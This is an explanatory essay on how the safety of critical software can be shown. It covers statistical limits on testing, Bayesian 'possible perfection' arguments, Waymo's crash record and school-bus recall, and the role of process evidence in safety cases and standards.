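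Butler and Finelli also examined several possible shortcuts, including running the tests faster than real time. This can work for a program that rarely receives an input. If it receives one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control program handles at least ten inputs per second, so the same test runs no faster than real time. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

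Another shortcut is to extrapolate from how a program improves as its developers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach Butler and Finelli's target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and matters less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

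Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. A feasible test may not reveal shared failures. For example, if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, they fail together 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, but a 100-year test would probably not show a single shared failure.

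Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the reliability targets for software or give up trying to show by experiment that it meets them. They found neither option very appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating what an observer should believe after a successful test. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of lasting another billion.

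Littlewood and Strigini applied similar reasoning to development methods. Suppose a method has produced sufficiently reliable software on all *n* projects so far. An observer with no other information should expect it to succeed on the next project with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 11/12, which still leaves a substantial chance, about 8%, that the next program will miss its reliability target.

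What testing can show depends on the system and on how many tests its owner can run, so these results do not set one limit for all software, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands. Showing that a program is at least that good takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and designers can add separate protection if the plant needs greater reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to require reliability measurement because it is practical for only some software. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

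### Is running a program like tossing a coin?

The testing rule assumes that each run of a program is like a toss of the same coin, with the same chance of failure every time. Daniels and Tudor argue that this assumption is usually wrong for software and makes people overconfident.

Their first example is a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs. The counter cannot go above 65,535, so after 65,535 correct runs it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Just before that failure, the testing rule would have given 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 0.00007.

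Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor add that test results apply only to the version tested, so the old results may not count after an update. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, since a fault that takes two hours to develop would never appear in the one-hour runs.

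Ladkin and Littlewood had answered much of this seven years earlier. They argued that the randomness lies in which inputs arrive, and that a program can store information and still fit the model as long as it regularly returns to a fixed starting state. Everything it receives between resets then counts as a single input. Some nuclear protection systems work this way. They monitor the plant briefly, act if necessary and then reset. If the counter in Daniels and Tudor's example also reset, it would not build up from one demand to the next.

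Ladkin and Littlewood also set strict conditions for using the model. Future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test or service record, and someone must have detected every failure. The first condition rules out the leap-day inference, because the record contains no 29 February. Software can also depend on inputs that its developers don't know about. In one assessment, developers insisted that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

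These conditions exclude a lot of software. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. Everything the system receives between start-up and shut-down counts as one input, and such a long sequence will almost never recur. They doubt the client could show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones.

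Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock that stores nothing between runs, so the disagreement is mostly about how many real systems meet the model's conditions. They have good grounds for distrusting most claims based on service history, but their examples show people misapplying the model rather than an error in the mathematics. Their objections also imply that rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. Butler and Finelli note that engineers need even more tests if the chance of failure changes during a flight. Daniels and Tudor's own defence of DO-178C relies on nearly 30 years of service, during which software and operating conditions also changed.

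For the S18, engineers could restart the brake controller before every flight and treat each flight as one demand. The test landings would have to include each kind of runway in the same proportion as airline flights do. Even then, if one landing in 100,000 is on a runway wet enough to make the controller release every brake, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen test landings would not reveal the problem.

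### Putting process evidence into the calculation

Reviews, proofs and a developer's record are also reasons to trust a program, but they are hard to express as a failure probability. Peter Bishop and colleagues derived a bound on that probability that requires only one judgement from an assessor.

Suppose the assessor is 1 − *x* confident that the failure probability is below *y*. In the worst case, the failure probability is only just below *y* if the assessor is right, and the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The chance of failure on a random demand is then at most

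(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Take a target of 0.001. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system meets it has *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, so the bound is

0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099,

which is 11 times the target. Most of this comes from the 1% doubt. If the assessor instead makes a claim ten times stricter, with *y* = 0.0001, then *x* can be at most 0.0009, so the assessor must be 99.91% confident. Even a claim that the system never fails needs 99.9% confidence.

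Expert judgement is unlikely to justify so much confidence. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts judged how likely a system's failure probability was to fall in each of six ranges. After they discussed and revised their answers, three doubters still gave the system a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine appeared to differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

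The bound is too pessimistic for a system that has passed any tests, because a system that fails every time would have failed the first test.

### The chance that a program has no faults

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked on "possible perfection", a way to combine process evidence with testing. An assessor estimates the chance that a program has no faults, and so will never fail, instead of estimating its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not evidence of a particular failure rate.

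Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give what they acknowledge is a simplified version of the calculation. The probability of failure is the chance that the program is faulty multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is faulty. Suppose a nuclear regulator wants a failure probability of 0.001 and accepts a 0.9 chance that the program has no faults. Testing needs to show only that a faulty program would fail less than once in 100 demands, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. At 99% confidence, that takes about 460 demands instead of 4,600.

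A fuller calculation also takes into account that passing tests makes the program less likely to be faulty. Start with a 0.9 chance of no faults, and suppose that a faulty program would fail on each demand with probability *q*. After 1,000 demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of failure on the next demand as

0.1 × *q*(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰].

Nobody knows *q*, so the cautious choice is the value that makes this expression largest. If *q* were much higher, the program would probably have failed during the tests. If it were much lower, the program would be unlikely to fail on the next demand. The worst value is about 0.001. A program with that failure probability has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the chance that the program is faulty falls from 10% to

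0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 3.9%.

Multiplying by 0.001 gives a chance of about 0.00004, or one in 25,000, that the next demand ends in failure. Spreading the doubt over several values of *q* cannot raise that chance.

An observer who started with a uniform prior, treating every failure probability as equally likely, would put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1/1,002, or about 0.001, which is 25 times the figure from combining tests with process evidence. Process evidence alone is much weaker, because a 10% chance of faults allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 if nobody has tested the program. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together because tests quickly reveal frequent failures, while process evidence makes it less likely that there are faults to cause rare ones.

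The result depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Initial chance of no faults | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 270,000 |

Even with an initial chance of 0.9, the worst-case failure rate for the S18 would be nearly 80 times its ceiling of one failure in two million landings. Bringing it down to the ceiling would take about 79,000 landings without a failure, or about two million with a uniform prior.

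Rushby also uses this approach to explain how aviation regulators can reasonably approve software without measuring its failure rate. Under the FAA's guidance, a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the life of all aircraft of one type. If there is a 0.9 chance that the software has no faults, there is at least a 0.9 chance that it never fails, however many flights the fleet makes. Test flights then provide some protection in case it does have faults. After 1,000 test flights without a failure, the chance of completing the next 9,000 flights without one is at least 93%, and each failure-free period of service supports confidence in a longer one.

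This explains why confidence can grow as a fleet flies, but no regulator would knowingly approve an airliner on this basis, because it leaves up to a 7% chance of a critical failure in the first 9,000 flights. Bloomfield and Rushby add that regulators who approved ten types of aircraft this way should expect one to have faults.

### What could justify 0.9?

A developer's record is one possible source of evidence. If a developer's last eight programs were all faultless, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of exactly 9/10 that the next one will be too. But someone would have to know that all eight were faultless, which takes far more evidence than a few years without an accident. The new program would also have to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

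Mathematical proof can rule out particular kinds of fault, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Such records would help assessors decide how much to trust a proof.

Assessors could also build up the estimate from the individual claims in a safety case. Rushby shows that if a sound argument relies on ten claims, each 99% likely to be true, its conclusion is at least 90% likely to be true. If one claim falls to 50%, the conclusion falls below 50%. With 100 independent claims at 99%, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such cautious calculations may struggle to reach 90%, so they expect assessors to rely on overall human judgement.

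That judgement is easier to defend for a short program than for a long one, because a long program has more places for mistakes. For large programs, assessors can use a weaker version of possible perfection, in which the program has either no faults or only a tiny chance of failing.

An assessor must also judge whether the developer followed the process. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the 737 MAX crashes do not refute their method, because Boeing did not follow established safety guidelines and the FAA's oversight was weak. But an assessor who had to choose a number before the crashes might not have known about these failings.

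The estimate also has to cover the requirements. Rushby counts software as fault-free if it meets its system requirements, so the S18's controller could be fault-free despite its rule about stopped wheels. If there is a 0.9 chance that the code meets its requirements and, independently, a 0.9 chance that the requirements contain no dangerous mistake, the chance that both are sound is 0.81. The worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 successful landings then doubles to about 0.00008. This figure holds only if the testers count every loss of braking as a failure, even when the controller did what its requirements specified.

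## What can accident figures show, and where do they mislead?

Cars crash far more often than airliners do, so a large fleet of driverless cars can build up a meaningful accident record within a few years. Outcome claims about these cars can therefore be based on experience as well as prediction, but they need as much scrutiny as claims about design or process.

American developers at first published descriptions of their designs, in the voluntary self-assessments mentioned earlier. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, still makes some claims about its design, such as that its system is "designed to mitigate or eliminate the top causes of fatal collisions", which include speeding and distracted driving. But a car that avoids those causes could still crash often for other reasons.

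### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now publishes crash rates too. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. This table compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published totals and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human rates as exact.

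| Worst result of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's crash figures are the company's own calculations, and they include crashes that were not its fault. Waymo has to report to NHTSA any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and it publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis.

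Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

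Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%.

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so the size of the benefit depends on the type of crash counted.

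Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%, and the judgements about reporting add more uncertainty. Waymo's advantage was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, probably because its software has little control over the driver behind. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often.

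IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% less often in San Francisco and 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small.

Even this study relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies report their crashes but not their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's results can't be taken as typical of the industry.

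### Compared with which drivers?

Waymo's cars have similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. Waymo's adjusted figures for human drivers are 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would have been 66%. A national average would also be misleading, because human crash rates differ between cities.

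Averages for human drivers also include people who are drunk or driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

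Researchers at Hunter College, working with an advocacy group, retracted a July 2026 comparison with professional drivers that had seemed to reverse the result. In Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion and Have Limited Safety Benefits*, they argued that robotaxis would replace New York's taxi and Uber drivers, who they said were 14 times safer than the city's average driver. They calculated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of these professionals. They withdrew the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire vehicles, according to Nessen (2026) in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The retraction doesn't undermine the case for using professional drivers as a benchmark, but the comparison needs reliable data.

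Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo partly addresses this by excluding freeways from the human figures. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, which leaves fewer people to injure. This must lower Waymo's injury figures somewhat. But the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

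### Are there enough miles to compare deaths?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for testing without a failure, 95% confidence requires

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

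without a single death. Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but its record was not free of deaths. By the time it had driven about 127 million miles, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, although they were not directly responsible for either. If both count, with one death in each, the same confidence requires about 580 million miles with no further deaths.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's calculated death rate per mile is higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. However, two deaths are too few to show that Waymo's underlying rate is higher. The 95% interval runs from about one-seventh of the American average to four and a half times it.

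The two rates also count different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death over both cars' mileage. A count of Waymo's fatal crashes includes the whole crash even if the other car isn't Waymo's. This makes Waymo look worse than a comparable group of human drivers.

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. The figures for serious injuries are encouraging, but they don't establish whether fatal crashes are less frequent, because a new kind of driver could have fewer serious crashes but a higher proportion of them could be fatal.

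### Old miles and new software

Most of Waymo's analyses combine every driverless mile to date, regardless of which software the cars were running. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, much as testers restart a failure-free run after a repair. Waymo replies that safety researchers often group different versions of a technology, and that dividing the miles by version makes real differences harder to detect.

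How soon accident figures can show that a new version of self-driving software is safer than human drivers depends on the harm being counted. Waymo drove close to 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. The fleet could cover that in about four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year even if nobody died, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

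Four weeks without a serious crash would also be weak evidence that an update had not made the cars less safe than before. If the update made serious crashes ten times as frequent, they would still be only about half as common as with human drivers, and the fleet would have roughly a one-in-five chance of completing the 14 million miles without one.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses.

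In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the way and move off too early. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the miles driven before then did not reveal the fault.

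Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and finished updating the cars on 17 November. A week later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo announced a recall in December but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

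On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers clearly do this too, but the immediate cause of this incident was different from the one Waymo had described in its recall. The incident also illustrates Missy Cummings's point that a claim about a driverless car's safety should include information about the people who assist it. Cummings is at George Mason University.

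In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars. This does not prove that the update failed, since some incidents may have had other causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is also an outcome claim, but a violation is cited only if somebody sees or films it, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

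Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault, so its crash rates would not have revealed it. If one of these cars had seriously injured a child, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%. An average over all driving can look excellent while one situation remains dangerous, in this case for children on foot. Waymo's monitoring and the school district's reports exposed the problem, which is a good reason to count violations and near misses as well as injuries.

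### Before there is a record

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars will injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers over the next few months, if they stay on similar streets and the software changes little. It is weaker evidence about freeways, and weaker still about snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo recorded these miles. Similarly, the Nimrod's early flights were no guide to the danger of in-flight refuelling. A prediction also depends on past failures being fully reported and numerous enough to measure the harm being predicted.

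Before its first driverless trip, a company has no driverless record, and it can build one only by exposing people to the risk it wants to measure. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the objection that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway. Waymo, by contrast, cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that argument applies only if the cars are already safer than human drivers, and the company needs evidence that they are before release.

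Simulation can supply some of the evidence that accident figures lack. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, crashes that people caused are a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes. Liu estimates that about 95% of driverless cars' accidents and disengagements (when the automation stops driving) happen in situations that are routine for people.

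Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by testing it against acceptance criteria and arguing for its safety in a safety case. It uses crash figures only after release, to check whether those methods are working. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend heavily on how well the work before release is done. For the August 2025 update, that work should have included asking how a car with a rule against holding up a bus would behave when the bus had stopped to let children cross. Rerunning tests with stopped school buses on the new prediction software might then have exposed the fault before any car used the software on the road.

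## What part should process evidence play in a safety case?

A company that has not yet released its product has no accident record to cite, so its safety case has to rely on tests, analysis and evidence about how people did the work. Engineers disagree about how much weight to give that last kind of evidence. Some would certify software mainly by examining the product, and others mainly by checking that its developer followed a standard. British regulators of nuclear power and air traffic control ask for both.

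### The baby walker and the pacemaker

Regulators apply generic process standards to software, including the software in pacemakers. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) imagine a regulator certifying a baby walker the same way, by evaluating the manufacturer's development process, list of materials, test plan and test results. In practice, regulators publish tests for the walker itself. One American standard includes tests of how much force it takes to tip a walker that has run into an obstacle, and how far a child can lean out before the walker falls over.

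Wassyng and colleagues compare relying on process evidence alone to trying someone for murder with only circumstantial evidence. A good process may produce good software on average, but that doesn't guarantee that the software in a particular patient's pacemaker is good.

Their baby walker example also shows how product tests can mislead. The two tipping tests could not show whether a walker would fall down a flight of stairs, so the standard needed further tests with the walker in motion. Canada eventually banned baby walkers, partly because even a well-made one may be unsafe if the idea behind it is bad. The S18's controller has a similar problem on a wet runway, where it passes every test its engineers derived from a bad requirement.

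Software is also much harder to test than a baby walker. A walker that withstands a strong push will withstand a weaker one, but a program that handles the inputs 20 and 40 correctly may fail at 30. Wassyng and colleagues give this as one reason regulators turned to process. Another is that engineers never agreed on which measurements of a program would show it is dependable.

They still want developers to produce an agreed set of documents, such as requirements, designs and test reports. Certifiers could then evaluate the documents and the software without considering the quality of the process the developer followed. This goes too far, because a certifier who reads only the test report may not be able to tell whether the testers were competent.

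### Certification and security holes

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found no established universal correlation between process and dependability. It called rigorous process essential to the chain of evidence but "not per se evidence of dependability". The National Academies' summary calls process-based claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

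Microsoft spent many millions of dollars getting Windows 2000 certified under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for computer security. It was certified at the fourth of seven levels, which commercial products seldom exceed. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added practical steps during development, such as working out how attackers might get in and running static analysis on the code. The National Research Council reports that before the new system had any certificate, its rate of critical vulnerabilities was about half that of Windows 2000.

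This is one comparison, and a committee member had taken part in the work at Microsoft. It is good evidence that certification at that level missed the mistakes that mattered, many of which were in code that evaluators did not examine closely. But it gives little reason to think that process doesn't matter, since analysing likely attacks and running static analysis are development practices too. Microsoft seems to have done better by choosing practices that addressed its actual problem.

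The committee was more favourable about aviation, but it denied that the good record of avionics software shows DO-178B's processes to be necessary or cost-effective. It cited the comparison of Level A and Level B military software, which is weak evidence if much of that software had not finished verification. It also cited a survey in which 59% of respondents said MC/DC, the test coverage measure for Level A, rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did. The survey is a reason to question the cost of MC/DC, but a technique that rarely finds errors may still be worth using on software whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

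In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson takes the committee's argument further, writing that even a system that never fails is not dependable unless someone has evidence that it won't. Evidence about the software itself has the advantage of not depending on whether the developer's methods work. Jackson also wants developers to state critical properties in terms of the physical world. At Warsaw, the relevant fact was whether the A320 was on the ground, but the software's requirements referred to signals that usually accompany this. If the engineers had written "on the ground", they would have had to justify treating those signals as equivalent to it.

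### The inductive gap

Safety arguments are nearly always inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. Habli and colleagues use the term "inductive gap" for the distance between a claim that a team followed a rigorous process and a claim that the software meets its required failure rate, and they consider this gap large. A systems engineer who asks whether the software has met its target usually learns only that the team followed the process for the software's level.

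They propose to narrow the gap with an argument about the product, which they illustrate with an air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. The software has two interlocks, built in different ways, and a premature launch requires both to fail. If the two really are diverse, each can have a less demanding target than the overall limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Nothing else in the design reduces the failure rate, so the argument then moves from the rate to how confident a reader should be that each interlock works. The evidence that it works comes from testing and a mathematical analysis of its possible states.

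Habli and colleagues then require this confidence to be "commensurate" with the target. But nobody has a way to convert confidence into failures per hour, so deciding whether it is commensurate is still a value judgement, much like the ones Redmill criticised in IEC 61508. Habli and colleagues accept that it is subjective. Writing out the argument at least lets a reader find the judgement and dispute it.

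Two engineers at Adelard describe an attempt to calculate a failure rate from the process. Guerra and Hinde, in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, treat each review or test as a barrier that catches some proportion of the mistakes. Suppose programmers make ten mistakes per thousand lines, and three successive barriers catch 80%, 80% and 75% of those that reach them. The number left per thousand lines is

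10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1.

A program of 20,000 lines would then contain about two faults. Under fairly standard assumptions, a program with *N* faults that has run for *T* hours has an average time between failures of at least

*e* × *T* / *N*, where *e* ≈ 2.718.

With two faults and 10,000 hours of running, that is about 13,600 hours. A program ten times longer that went through the same process would have 20 faults, and the figure would fall to about 1,360 hours. Guerra and Hinde point out that IEC 61508 requires the same verification regardless of a program's length, so the same certificate can mean quite different things for a small program and a large one.

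This kind of calculation gives process evidence a definite place in an argument about outcomes, but it needs real data on how many mistakes people make and how many each barrier catches. Guerra and Hinde know of no evidence that any standard's required techniques are enough to meet its target.

### What standards have in their favour

With a standard, developers can know in advance what a regulator will want. Wassyng and colleagues praise the Common Criteria for this, despite their other criticisms, and describe what can happen without it at a Canadian nuclear power station. In 1988, regulators were struggling to decide whether to license the Darlington station, the first in Canada with a software-controlled shutdown system. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, they required mathematical proofs that the software was correct, which filled more than twenty large binders. The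 regulators licensed the station but ordered a complete redesign of the software to make it easier to maintain.

For the redesign, the company asked the regulator to comment beforehand on its planned submission, and licensing went much more smoothly. The submission included product evidence in the form of proofs that the design met the requirements. A regulator can therefore make certification predictable by agreeing on the evidence in advance, without relying mainly on process compliance.

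Process standards aren't always predictable either. In the survey that the National Research Council cited, 76% of respondents acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent with one another. Regulators later reduced the variation with extra guidance and training.

Standards also preserve what earlier engineers learned. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both people who write safety cases but ignore this knowledge and people who think compliance is sufficient. The National Research Council wanted to let developers choose their own methods, but it advised those unfamiliar with the industry's best practices to adopt them first and to depart from them only in extraordinary circumstances.

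Some of this experience concerns the product. Nuclear standards, for example, call for separating critical systems from less critical ones and for designs that survive any single failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Safety Justification Frameworks* that such rules limit the effects of a failure and often lead to simpler designs. Complying with such a rule is direct evidence of how the system is built. Experience helps less with new technology, because standards take years to cover it.

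Defenders of standards also worry that developers will argue in their own favour. Nancy Leveson writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case, for example, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Under a standard, developers at least have to answer questions they didn't choose.

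But a developer can also influence what a standard examines. Under the Common Criteria, software companies could often leave problematic features out of the version that evaluators assessed, and they typically hired contractors to write the required documents.

The baby walker comparison also counts against safety cases. Walker manufacturers have to pass tests somebody else wrote, while the author of a safety case proposes what should count as enough evidence. The regulator therefore needs staff who can find bad reasoning and missing counter-evidence, which is harder than auditing compliance. Habli and colleagues think published examples would help, but companies keep successful safety cases confidential, and developers might copy any examples as if they were compulsory. Jackson suggests that a case should take much less effort to check than to write, and that no step in it should depend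 on the certifier's intuition.

### Direct and backing evidence

Much of the disagreement disappears once process evidence has a narrower task. Weaver and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence by what each does for a claim:

- Direct evidence shows that the software meets the claim. An analysis of the longest time a program can take to respond is direct evidence that it responds in time.
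- Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example because the analysts were competent and examined the version that the customer received.
- Reinforcement evidence extends direct evidence to a more demanding claim than it could support alone. A record of safe service by similar systems can do this.

A claim normally needs both direct and backing evidence, and needs reinforcement only when these are too weak. Weaver and colleagues would require at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical claim, instead of using integrity levels. They prefer items that rest on different theories, such as a test and a static analysis, which examines the program without running it. Two items are not independent if both rely on the same wrong information.

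This approach can also deal with old or off-the-shelf software whose makers followed no safety standard. Weaver and colleagues presented it as an unconventional proposal that still needed validation against existing standards.

An early version of it underlies SW01, the British rules on software for air traffic control, which separate direct from backing evidence. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) made SW01 mandatory in December 2002. The CAA says SW01's main objective is to reduce the risks of deploying such software "to a tolerable level". This is a claim about outcomes, and the developer has to argue for it. The CAA's *CAP 670* (2019) still includes SW01, with an appendix on arguments and evidence.

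Hawkins and Kelly's *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* gives three questions for assessing an item of evidence. Can this type of evidence support the claim? Can this particular item support it? Can the reader trust the item? A test could in principle show that the S18's brakes respond quickly, so it passes the first question. A test of an older version of the controller would fail the second, and a test with an unreliable clock would fail the third.

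Process evidence is most useful for answering the third question. Hawkins and Kelly list reasons test results can be untrustworthy. For example, the testers may be incompetent or may be checking their own code, or someone may have written down the wrong expected result, so that a faulty program passes. Habli and colleagues therefore hold that a weak process can undermine apparently strong product evidence, including mathematical proofs. They want each item of evidence to come with a short argument explaining why readers should trust it. The process should be most rigorous where the safety case relies most on its results.

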